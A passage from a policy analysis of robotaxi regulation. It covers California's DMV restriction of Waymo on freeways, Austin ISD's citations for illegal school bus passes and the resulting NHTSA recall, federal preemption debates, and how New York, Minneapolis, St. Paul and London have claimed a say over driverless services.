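Speed is not on this list, but the list is explicitly open-ended. Every permit also has a maximum speed, and a company must apply again before raising it by more than 15 miles an hour, or before adding a new area or type of road.

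The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. It can skip the notice if it finds an "imminent hazard", or if the company has misrepresented safety information or put undisclosed driverless functions on the road. It can also skip the notice if the driving software is under an open federal recall, but only for the cars the recall covers. A company that loses permission without notice has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an officer the director picks from the department's staff, hears the case.

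The DMV has wide discretion. It must refuse a deployment permit if it isn't satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". The legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out that the regulations don't define this phrase. Such vagueness lets a regulator act on dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but it also makes it hard for a company or a city to know in advance what will trigger an order.

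### What companies must report

A company with a deployment permit must send the DMV its full NHTSA report on any crash in California by the federal deadline. If NHTSA rescinds its reporting order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version. Every quarter, the company must report the miles each car drove on its own and each time a car became immobilized. For cars whose software can hand control back to a person in the driver's seat, the company must also report each time that person took over because the system had failed.

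The California DMV used to ask for broader reports during testing, covering every time a car's autonomous mode switched off. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules, the DMV argued that these reports had not given meaningful safety insights because they counted takeovers that drivers made out of caution. Dropping them is reasonable, since a careful firm could look worse than a careless one. But the company now decides whether a takeover followed a real malfunction, and so whether it gets reported to the DMV.

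The DMV can also ask about a particular incident by sending a Preliminary Information Notice, which requires the company to explain the event and hand over evidence such as video. The deadline is short if the DMV thinks there is an imminent hazard. A report from a local agency or a member of the public can prompt a notice, as can a social media post, but cities and bystanders cannot make the DMV finish the inquiry.

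### Waymo and the construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active freeway construction zones, and that month the company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it recalled 3,871 cars, according to the federal filing cited in TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 entries into highway work zones. It was the company's sixth recall, and an earlier one involved cars that passed stopped school buses. *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (Popa, 2026) reported that one rider who had expected to die received three free rides.

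A recall of this kind is done by updating the software, so no car has to go to a garage. Waymo said it had made updates and other improvements, and it began returning to freeways at the end of July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

The fix lasted a little over three months. On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars conducting a traffic break, in which officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. In a driver's video, which spread widely, an officer swerves in front of the robotaxi to make it slow down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

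On November 11 the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits to keep the company's cars off every freeway in the state, but the order did not become public until November 17. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering zones where crews were working. *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes him telling KQED that this had happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents. His statement does not make clear how much of the summer's pause was the DMV's decision and how much was Waymo's.

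Waymo replied that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions and were largely isolated. It was providing more than half a million trips a week, so the failures were rare. But three cars made the same mistake at one closure, after a recall meant to prevent it, which suggests a flaw in the software they share. People also drive into work zones by mistake, but usually one at a time and for different reasons. Waymo's failures put road crews at risk rather than its customers.

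The best thing about the Waymo order is arguably that it came before anyone was hurt. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the Burlingame closure, whereas it suspended Cruise 22 days after a woman had been badly injured. Being able to bar Waymo from one type of road probably made it easier to act early, since closing its whole California service over a freeway problem would have stranded hundreds of thousands of riders and invited opposition.

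The DMV didn't have to weigh how the restriction would affect riders and city traffic. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) noted that some riders would face longer trips because their cars must now use surface streets. The extra miles add to city traffic.

### A California order and a national halt

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its freeway markets outside California, though the California DMV has no authority there. Waymo said it wanted to evaluate its performance. It also had good reasons to be cautious, because its cars elsewhere presumably had the same weakness, and a crash in an Arizona work zone would have been hard to explain to California officials deciding whether to allow freeway rides again.

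Cruise had done the same in 2023. In both cases, California's regulator changed what a company did in places where the regulator had no power, and people in Phoenix and Austin benefited from California's rules without having such rules of their own. They can't count on that benefit, because the company chose to make the change outside California and can reverse it there without asking the DMV.

To have its California freeway restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their "operational design domain", the set of conditions a company declares its cars can handle alone. The DMV will review the evidence and can keep the restriction if it finds that faults remain. In the meantime, Waymo can test on freeways with what it calls a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car (Paoletto, 2026,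 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The latest reports, from the second half of November 2026, said the restriction was still in force and the DMV had given no date for a decision.

### Relying on the company's own account

Most of what the DMV knows about a driverless car comes from the company that runs it, and Cruise's case shows why this reliance is dangerous. The woman under the car was in no condition to describe what it had done, the Nissan's driver had fled, and Cruise's cameras had the best record of the dragging.

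The 2026 rules make it riskier for companies to mislead the DMV. Companies must sign their application documents under penalty of perjury. A misleading answer in any later submission is grounds for suspension, and a misrepresentation about safety is grounds for immediate suspension. The DMV also gets some evidence from police. An officer who writes a notice of noncompliance without pulling the car over must send the DMV a copy, which isn't required after a traffic stop.

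The deployment rules require a recorder that saves sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. Surprisingly, given what happened with Cruise, the rules set no minimum for the time after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, and Cruise did have it, but a company that recorded only what the rules require would have no record of its car dragging someone after a collision.

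Applications have a similar weakness. A company must present a "safety case", a structured argument that its cars are safe enough. An earlier draft would have required the company to include its evidence, but the final version requires only a description of how the evidence supports the argument. The California DMV explained that the underlying material may be highly technical and voluminous. That is true, and a department given all the engineering files might understand less. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the case, but if they see only the description, they can't check the evidence itself. The deployment rules don't provide for spot checks of a company's logs.

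Partial restrictions may also make firms more willing to disclose dangerous flaws. If the only penalty for a flaw is losing the whole business, managers have a strong reason to keep quiet about it. A firm could accept losing freeway access for a few months as a consequence of being honest. This works only if the penalty for concealment is still much heavier than the penalty for the flaw, so the DMV's power to suspend all of a firm's operations matters even when the DMV doesn't use it.

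Evidence from outside the companies is strongest for failures the public can see, such as a robotaxi trying to get past the Highway Patrol on Interstate 280 or driving through a road crew's cones. Nobody outside Waymo can see how many remote staff it has on duty, and the company withheld that number from San Francisco's supervisors.

The same problem will return when Waymo applies to use the freeways again. Under the rules, a company asks the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied. Waymo thought it had fixed this fault in July. The DMV decides what satisfies it, so it could insist on watching the cars approach a staged closure, with cones, trucks and a patrol car, before lifting the restriction.

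## Austin, where the city may not regulate robotaxis

Texas required less of robotaxi companies than California did. In 2017 the Legislature barred cities and state agencies from imposing any "franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the 2025 act that amended the law, reproduces that wording. A driverless car needed insurance, registration, a recording device and the ability to obey traffic law, but no official had to approve it before it carried passengers.

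Policymakers and transportation experts said the ban on local rules was necessary for the industry to grow, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Austin has been a testing ground since the mid-2010s, and in a single week in February 2026 Waymo expanded onto the streets of San Antonio, Dallas and Houston. Waymo had met San Antonio's police and fire departments in late 2025 to familiarize them with its cars, but emergency officials in Dallas were still working out their procedures in March.

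### What the state can check and what it can revoke

The 2025 law, which passed the Senate 30 to 1 and the House 96 to 42, requires companies that carry passengers or goods with no human driver to get state authorization. State agencies may now regulate automated vehicles as long as they do not discriminate against them, but cities still may not regulate them. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) began accepting applications in April 2026, according to TxDMV's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), and started enforcing the requirement on May 28.

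An applicant gives its contact details, describes its vehicles and states in writing that each one can obey traffic law, meets federal standards, has insurance and can bring itself to a safe stop if the software fails. It also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews, covering how to reach the company's staff and tow the car. Once TxDMV has verified that the application is complete, it "shall approve" it. The authorization never expires. TxDMV lacks the discretion California's DMV has to refuse a permit, and the statute doesn't require crash data or a safety case.

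TxDMV can act on safety grounds only if a car is in unsafe condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, "serious bodily injury". Texas criminal law reserves that term for injuries that risk death or do lasting damage. Even then, the process gives the company several chances:

1. TxDMV sends a notice with its evidence and a reasonable period to correct the problem.
2. The company corrects it and certifies that it has done so, explaining how.
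3. If the company fails to do this, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke or restrict. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and TxDMV has 10 more to answer.
4. Only then does the penalty take effect. The company can still demand a hearing, and if the state doesn't hold one within 60 days, the authorization comes back automatically.

Oddly, TxDMV can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork, but not for running a dangerous car.

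In June 2026 TxDMV opened an online complaint process for the public. The Dallas Express reported that the department is unlikely to act on complaints that don't meet the serious-injury threshold. A complaint about a robotaxi that blocked the same bus lane every morning would probably not qualify. If TxDMV has taken any action against Waymo, it has not kept the company off the road. Weaver (2026) reported in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* that Waymo was still selling freeway rides in Austin that November and stopped only after California's regulators stepped in.

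### Nineteen school buses in one autumn

The 2025-26 school year began in Austin nine months before the state could enforce any of this. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor, BusPatrol, screens the footage and sends likely violations to the district's police, who mail a $300 citation to the car's registered owner. BusPatrol funds the program from the fines, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. This gives the company a reason to flag more cars, but an officer decides each case.

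*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the company's account of what went wrong. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After it released software in August 2025 that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. As with Cruise's pull-over maneuver, a behavior that cities usually want became dangerous when the software misread the situation.

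The first federal inquiry followed an incident in Atlanta, where a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in September. On October 17, after media reports, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company installed a fix across its fleet between November 5 and 17.

On November 5 Waymo wrote to Austin ISD that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). They counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's assurance. In one, a Waymo drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the cars involved in the last five passes may not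 yet have had the update, because the rollout lasted until November 17. But the district had no way to know that, and Waymo had told it the problem was dealt with.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, and the district could not order it to comply. Those hours cover most of both rush hours, so agreeing would have cost Waymo a good deal of business. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, told The Texas Tribune that at a meeting that month Waymo officials had rejected the district's view that the cars threatened students. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company maintained that its fix had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

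NHTSA then took up the district's complaint. On November 24 Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at the hours the district had listed and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on December 2 to conduct one, and the company filed it on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove, but it required Waymo to explain the fault on the public record and allowed NHTSA to examine later whether the remedy had worked.

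The filing linked 12 citations to the fault, at least seven fewer than the district counted, which suggests the fault was not the only reason Waymos passed buses.

### The violations after the fix

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test. More violations followed on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. That brought the total to 24.

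The January case had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The Waymo had yielded correctly until it received the agent's answer, so no update to its yielding behavior would have prevented this.

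Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another Waymo passed a loading bus on March 25 and that the NTSB added the incident to its investigation. The safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until 2027 or early 2028.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. The query does not establish that the remedy failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After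 the* (2026).

Those two statements can both be true. Most of Austin's citations date from before the fix, with 19 by November 20 and only about six more by early March. If most of NHTSA's incidents came afterwards, the agency must be counting many that Austin never ticketed, either in other cities or out of view of the district's cameras. NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents there were or whether the rate fell while Waymo's service grew.

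### Are the cars worse than people?

Waymo's defenders can reasonably argue that keeping its cars off the road at school hours would have put some of their passengers into cars driven by people, who also pass school buses illegally. School transportation officials estimate that American drivers do so 42 million times a year, Education Week (2026) reported. Austin ISD had issued more than 7,000 citations by January, of which Waymo received 24, or about one in 300. The company told FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. No Waymo struck a child in the Austin incidents.

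Pickford replied by comparing how drivers and Waymo learn from citations. About 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation, whereas Waymo received two dozen. The comparison is a little unfair, because a whole fleet meets many more buses than one driver does. A fair comparison needs the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo and for everyone else, and neither side has published it. Still, Waymo can correct all its cars at once, so it is fair to expect a ticket to do more to change its driving than an individual driver's.

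### What video and tickets achieved

The district could issue the tickets because the rule against passing school buses applies to everyone, and a 2015 city ordinance had set up the camera program before Texas barred local rules on automated vehicles. Texas is stricter than California on citations. Under its 2025 law, the company holding the authorization receives a citation that, unlike a California notice of noncompliance, carries an ordinary fine.

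The fines had little effect. Waymo paid all 25 tickets issued by early March on time, about $7,500 in total. The videos mattered more, because they gave federal officials dates, places and pictures that Waymo could not easily dispute. NHTSA cited the district's count to Waymo within four days of the district's letter, and the NTSB's investigation focused on Austin. The district never got the pause it asked for. It probably helped bring about the recall, although the fix was already under way and the Atlanta case had prompted the first inquiry.

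Few local bodies could do the same. A district without cameras on its buses would have had only occasional complaints from drivers or parents.

### The city's log, and an ambulance

By March 2026, Austin's own public dashboard listed 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers' directions. Few were collisions. In 2024 the city recorded two collisions involving a self-driving car, in a county that had 15,872 crashes that year. The records show a pattern of problems, but the city has no power to impose conditions in response.

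The city can still prepare for robotaxis. On March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in the downtown nightlife district. A Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way there, and the ambulance driver had to find another route. Within two minutes of arriving, a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it into a parking garage. Emergency officials said the delay had not significantly affected patients or the wider response. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs the transportation-safety group Farm & City, pointed out that officers had no way to move such a car four years earlier.

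Waymo offers training to emergency crews and publishes a guide for police, and this cooperation worked without any city rule. But Waymo had its own reason to cooperate, because a video of its car blocking an ambulance would be bad publicity. The district's school-hours request was harder because granting it would have cost Waymo money.

### Tesla's launch

Tesla began selling robotaxi rides to invited customers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. The Legislature had just passed the authorization law, and several Democratic legislators had asked Tesla to wait until it took effect that September. Waiting would have changed little, since companies did not need an authorization until the following May.

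The city had no right to a launch date, a map of the service area or a count of the cars. What its staff learned before the launch depended on what Tesla chose to tell them. Austin says it offers companies its staff's knowledge of local streets as they enter the market, which makes sense for a city that can't set terms. The 2025 law still doesn't require companies to tell the city anything, and the emergency plan goes to the state's Department of Public Safety.

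### Recalls and the new federal rules

That leaves the federal government as the only authority that covers the cars in every state. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval from NHTSA, which looks for safety defects once the vehicles are on the road. The agency can order a recall, though companies usually file one themselves once an investigation is under way, as Waymo did. The query NHTSA opened in November could lead it to demand another recall.

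This system is slow for a problem that recurs every school morning. Almost 11 months passed between Waymo's recall filing and the query into whether the recall had worked. A recall can require new software, but the January pass followed a wrong answer from a person in Michigan, and it is less clear what the defective equipment would be in that case. Still, Waymo's fix reached every city the company served, including Atlanta, which no Austin ordinance could have ensured.

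NHTSA is now working on rules for how automated vehicles behave. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, described the plan in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency intends to ask for public comment, identify "behavioral competencies" the vehicles should have, and write tests to measure them. It hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be certain whether their cars pass.

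A federal test would give companies certainty and might give cities a minimum standard that they can't write themselves. But passing a test is limited evidence of safe driving. Waymo's November fix passed the company's own validation, yet its cars kept driving past buses in Austin. A useful federal test would need to vary the buses, the lighting and the traffic, and probably include the remote staff.

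In June 2026 the same agency also proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla introduce its Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without human controls. Morrison also wants to drop mirrors from cars that no human will drive. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has defended federal rollbacks as a way to improve efficiency and make the industry more competitive, while safety advocates argue that they weaken safety and accountability, according to School Bus Fleet.

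### Preemption in Congress

A federal standard on driving behavior could also limit the states. Under the existing vehicle safety statute, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may not enforce a different one. No federal standard yet covers how a car should act around a school bus or a construction zone, which leaves regulators like California's room to set their own rules. NHTSA could narrow that room without a vote in Congress, depending on how it writes its rules.

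Some members of Congress want to preempt state and local rules on automated vehicles by statute. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate did not. The bill would have barred states and cities from making their own rules on the design, construction and performance of automated vehicles, while leaving them control of traffic law, licensing and insurance. House members introduced a bill with the same name in 2026. Congress could also add a preemption clause to a larger bill, as it often does with smaller measures. One such bill is the BUILD America 250 Act, introduced in May 2026, which would renew federal highway and transit programs for five years at a cost of $580 billion, according to NACo (2026), the national association of counties.

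Supporters of federal preemption want one set of rules for a car that drives the same way everywhere. Austin partly supports their case, because the fault was in shared software and the remedy had to be national. But the evidence came from a school district, which noticed that the cars were still passing buses after Waymo had told it the problem was solved. Texas has preempted city rules since 2017, and Austin ISD still filmed its buses and mailed tickets, so federal preemption would not necessarily stop a district from doing either. If the final wording treated a ban on driving during school hours as a rule about the vehicle's performance and not about the road, it would stop a state from imposing such a ban, which Austin ISD could only ask for.

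## Robotaxis in New York, Minneapolis and London, where cities have claimed a say

San Francisco and Austin started asking for rules after driverless cars were already on their streets. New York, Minneapolis and London took up the question earlier, while companies were still testing there with people behind the wheel. In New York and London, a company needs official approval before it can sell driverless rides, so a deadlock keeps the cars out. Minnesota has no clear state law on driverless cars, so companies could probably operate them in Minneapolis during a deadlock.

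### New York's test permits and the plan its governor dropped

Companies need approval from both the state and the city's transportation department to test autonomous cars on New York City's streets. Waymo obtained both in 2025, on condition that someone sat behind the wheel at all times. The city's permit ran for six months, according to *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026).

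*Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that Waymo drove thousands of autonomous miles under the permit, filed 10 reports and met the department's staff more than 20 times. San Francisco has no power to grant such a permit, and its supervisors had to hold a public hearing to question Waymo about the December blackout.

The permit did not let Waymo sell rides. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in her state budget to legalize commercial robotaxi pilots everywhere in the state except New York City (Popa 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). Municipalities such as Buffalo and Albany could have opted in, and each company would have paid $1 million to take part (Jefferson 2026, *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*). The plan would have let municipalities outside New York City decide before the cars arrived,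 which is roughly what San Diego's council later asked of California.

Hochul withdrew the plan in February, before legislators had formally considered it, citing pushback from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". New York therefore kept robotaxis out without a public vote, much as other places let them in without one. Any upstate city that wanted the cars also lost its chance to approve them.

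Two Bronx legislators, Assembly Member Karines Reyes and Senator Luis Sepulveda, introduced a bill to ban robotaxis. By September 2026 Waymo's city testing permit had expired, and no company had approval to run driverless service in the state.

The city deserves only part of the credit that Popa's headline gives it for defeating Waymo. Mayor Zohran Mamdani opposed the company's entry and said he would weigh taxi drivers' interests when deciding on rules, according to *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now* (Sayers, 2026). But Hochul's plan had never covered the city, and existing law already stopped Waymo from selling driverless rides there. Through its own permit, the city got the reports, the meetings and a person in every test car.

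### Medallion debts and lobbyists

Labor unions and safety advocates opposed Hochul's plan, in an unusual alliance with the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber backs. Yellow-cab drivers have particular reason to fear more competition. A yellow cab needs a medallion, a license that the city issues in limited numbers. Medallions sold for more than $1 million at their peak in 2014, and many drivers borrowed most of the price. Medallion values collapsed as Uber grew and lenders tightened credit, which left drivers owing far more than their medallions were worth. In 2021, after drivers went on a hunger strike, the city agreed to guarantee loans that lenders had reduced.

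Drivers want a decision before robotaxis arrive because debt relief came years after Uber had taken much of their business. The relief also gives the city a financial interest, since it could have to pay if robotaxis cut fares and more medallion owners default.

Jefferson (2026) reported in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* that Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying the state in the first half of 2026. Uber and a group it funds, Citizens for Affordable Rates, reported spending $13.8 million, mostly on a campaign to change the state's car-insurance law. Two of the three changes the campaign sought became law. Jefferson pointed out that Waymo both spent less and achieved less than Uber.

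Money probably helped Uber, but these totals can't show that more of it would have saved the robotaxi plan. Hochul dropped the plan in the second month of that half-year, after which Waymo had little reason to keep spending. The two campaigns also faced different opponents. The state's trial lawyers, whom Hochul cast as the special interest in the insurance fight, spent $715,000.

In September, Waymo tried another method, backing a new group called A Better Road Forward. The group launched as a "statewide coalition of New Yorkers", with plans for community events, advertising and a website of testimonials. Waymo confirmed that it funds, advises and supports the group, and said the group's leaders speak for themselves. The advisory board includes Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the City Council, and Mark Schroeder, who ran the state's motor vehicle department for nearly a decade. Schroeder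 said part of his role was talking to legislators and unions, whose members had staffed his department.

In 2015, Uber could fight New York's mayor by sending a petition to riders who already had its app. Waymo has no riders in New York, so it has to find supporters another way. Its efforts invite the usual suspicion of paid campaigns, but Waymo fairly argues that future customers have no voice, since most people who might prefer a robotaxi have never been offered one, whereas taxi drivers already know what they stand to lose.

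### Tesla arrives without asking

In late August 2026, while Waymo had no permit, Tesla Cybercabs began appearing in New York. Each had a steering wheel with a person sitting behind it, unlike the version Tesla launched for riders in Texas and Florida in early September, which has no steering wheel. Two of the cars in New York carried Texas license plates. Tesla had not told the city it was coming, and transportation officials contacted the company after spotting the cars.

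Vincent Barone, a spokesman for the department, said Tesla didn't need a permit because it was testing "Level 2" automation, in which a person must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Waymo's system is "Level 4", meaning the car can do all the driving itself. The levels come from an industry scale that runs from 0 to 5, and New York requires permits only for testing the more capable systems.

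This makes some sense, because many drivers already own cars that steer and brake under their supervision, and a permit rule for all such systems would cover thousands of private owners. But for companies building robotaxis, the rule perversely means less scrutiny of the human driver when the system relies on that driver more. Waymo and Tesla both tested with a person behind the wheel. Waymo had to file reports, but the city required nothing from Tesla because its system could do less without that person.

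Uber had made a similar argument for the Volvos it tested in San Francisco in 2016, and California rejected it. New York's officials accepted the distinction.

A rule could depend on what the company is trying to build. Britain's law on automated passenger services covers vehicles that can drive themselves and vehicles in a trial "with the aim of developing" them. If New York's permit rules used a similar test, Tesla would find it hard to argue that it was only trying out a driver's aid, because it had advertised jobs in Queens and Buffalo for "AI safety operators" and "data collection supervisors" for self-driving cars.

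Bruce Schaller, an analyst who studied Uber's rise in New York, speculated that Tesla might be trying to build a constituency large enough to overwhelm regulators. Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, thought that Tesla was creating an illusion for the stock market and that its technology was not ready. If Wansley is right, a driverless launch is not close, but New Yorkers are sharing the road with a system that depends on an employee paying attention. The city didn't know how long the tests would last, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many cars were taking part.

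### Minneapolis votes on a human monitor

Waymo began test-driving in Minneapolis in the winter of 2025-26, with people behind the wheel. It had not started taking customers when the City Council passed an ordinance on October 1, 2026, with seven of its 13 members voting in favor. The main requirement was a human safety monitor in the driver's seat of each autonomous rideshare vehicle, according to NBC News' *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules* (2026).

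Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the Minneapolis ordinance on autonomous rideshares and told a local television station that it didn't make sense (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). He called it a back-door ban on companies like Waymo and wanted "thoughtful regulation for safety" instead, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). On October 15 the council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto (MPR News, 2026; CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), two votes short of the nine it needed.

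Frey was right about the likely effect. A company that must pay someone to sit in each car saves nothing on labor, and it still has to pay for the sensors, software and remote staff. Few firms would operate on those terms, except to gather data. The ordinance's supporters were fairly open about this, arguing that it would protect thousands of rideshare jobs. Robin Wonsley, a council member who backed it, also cited physical danger from robotaxis and promised to try again.

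A monitor is a reasonable safety measure for a new service, and the companies use one themselves when they start testing in a city. It is harder to decide when to remove the monitor. Frey's objection would be much weaker against a rule that let a company do so after a set number of miles with few interventions. Council members who mainly want to protect jobs would have no reason to support such a rule, because a company could eventually satisfy it. The council would then have to decide whether its concern was the cars' safety or the drivers' income, and it might not have seven votes for either one alone.

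Unlike San Francisco and Austin, Minneapolis held a public debate and a recorded vote by local officials before any robotaxi there carried a paying passenger, but the process produced no rules. Waymo can continue testing, and Minnesota's legislature could decide the matter for every city in the state, as Texas did in 2017.

### St. Paul studies first

Across the river, St. Paul's council took a slower route the day before the override vote, directing the city's planning commission to study autonomous vehicles and suggest guardrails on safety, data-sharing and worker protections. The council had heard from disability advocates and rideshare drivers. MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026) quotes Rebecca Noecker, the council president, as saying that the city had "breathing room" because no company was about to launch. She thought human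 monitors might be an answer but considered it too early to say.

Council member Hwa Jeong Kim connected the issue to immigrants, who make up more than half of Minnesota's rideshare drivers. The study doesn't commit the council to any action, and it would be of little use if Waymo started service before the commission reported. Residents have already seen the company's test cars in St. Paul. But the study could help the council find out which risks a local rule would reduce, and a mayor should find it harder to dismiss a rule based on those findings as a disguised ban.

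### London's power to refuse

Britain wrote local consent into national law. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can grant a company a permit to run an "automated passenger service", exempt from ordinary taxi, minicab and bus licensing. But if the service would otherwise need a taxi or minicab license, the secretary first needs the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it would run. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport agency, which also runs the city's buses and Underground.

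The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), sets out the usual course of an application:

1. The company discusses its plan with TfL. These talks are voluntary and have no time limit.
2. The company applies to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which handles permits for the transport secretary. A separate national agency judges whether the car can drive itself safely and legally.
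3. If the DVSA is content with the application, it asks TfL in writing for consent. TfL has six weeks to answer yes or no.
4. If TfL refuses and gives written reasons, the application ends. If it doesn't reply, or refuses without reasons, the law treats it as having consented.
5. If TfL consents, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit.

TfL cannot attach conditions to its formal consent, so any bargaining has to happen earlier, when TfL can tell the company what changes it wants and the company can revise its application. The DVSA may not then alter the service TfL agreed to. The permit can include conditions, and the national authority can penalize a company that breaks them.

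The act sets no criteria for consent. According to the guidance, authorities may consider local transport plans, the number and type of vehicles, the hours of service, pick-up points and the miles cars drive empty between passengers. They don't have to assess whether the software drives safely. This division of responsibility is close to the one that American governors and mayors have urged Congress to adopt.

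London can judge robotaxis against two targets in its transport strategy. The city aims to cut traffic by up to 15% and to have people make 80% of trips on foot, by bicycle or by public transport, according to *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*, published by CILT, a professional body for transport. A large fleet could work against both targets, but Thomas Ableman, the former TfL director, told the London Assembly's transport committee that the cars could contribute to the strategy if the regulation was right.

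techUK, a trade body for technology companies, tried to narrow this discretion by asking the government to require consenting authorities to have regard to national guidance. The published guidance is non-statutory and does not prescribe how an authority should decide.

### Why London still has drivers in the front seat

Kersley (2026) reported in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* that the government had promised robotaxis in the capital by spring 2026. The permit scheme opened for applications on May 15. Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers on September 3, but in cars that TfL had licensed as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs. These cars must have a licensed driver in the front seat. Popa (2026) explained in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the driver stays legally responsible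 even while the software is steering. No operator had yet completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London.

TfL approved a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The service began with 12, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. The limits on fleet size and duration, and having a person answerable for each car, are the closest any of these cities has come to setting terms for a commercial service. They came under ordinary minicab licensing, not the new consent power.

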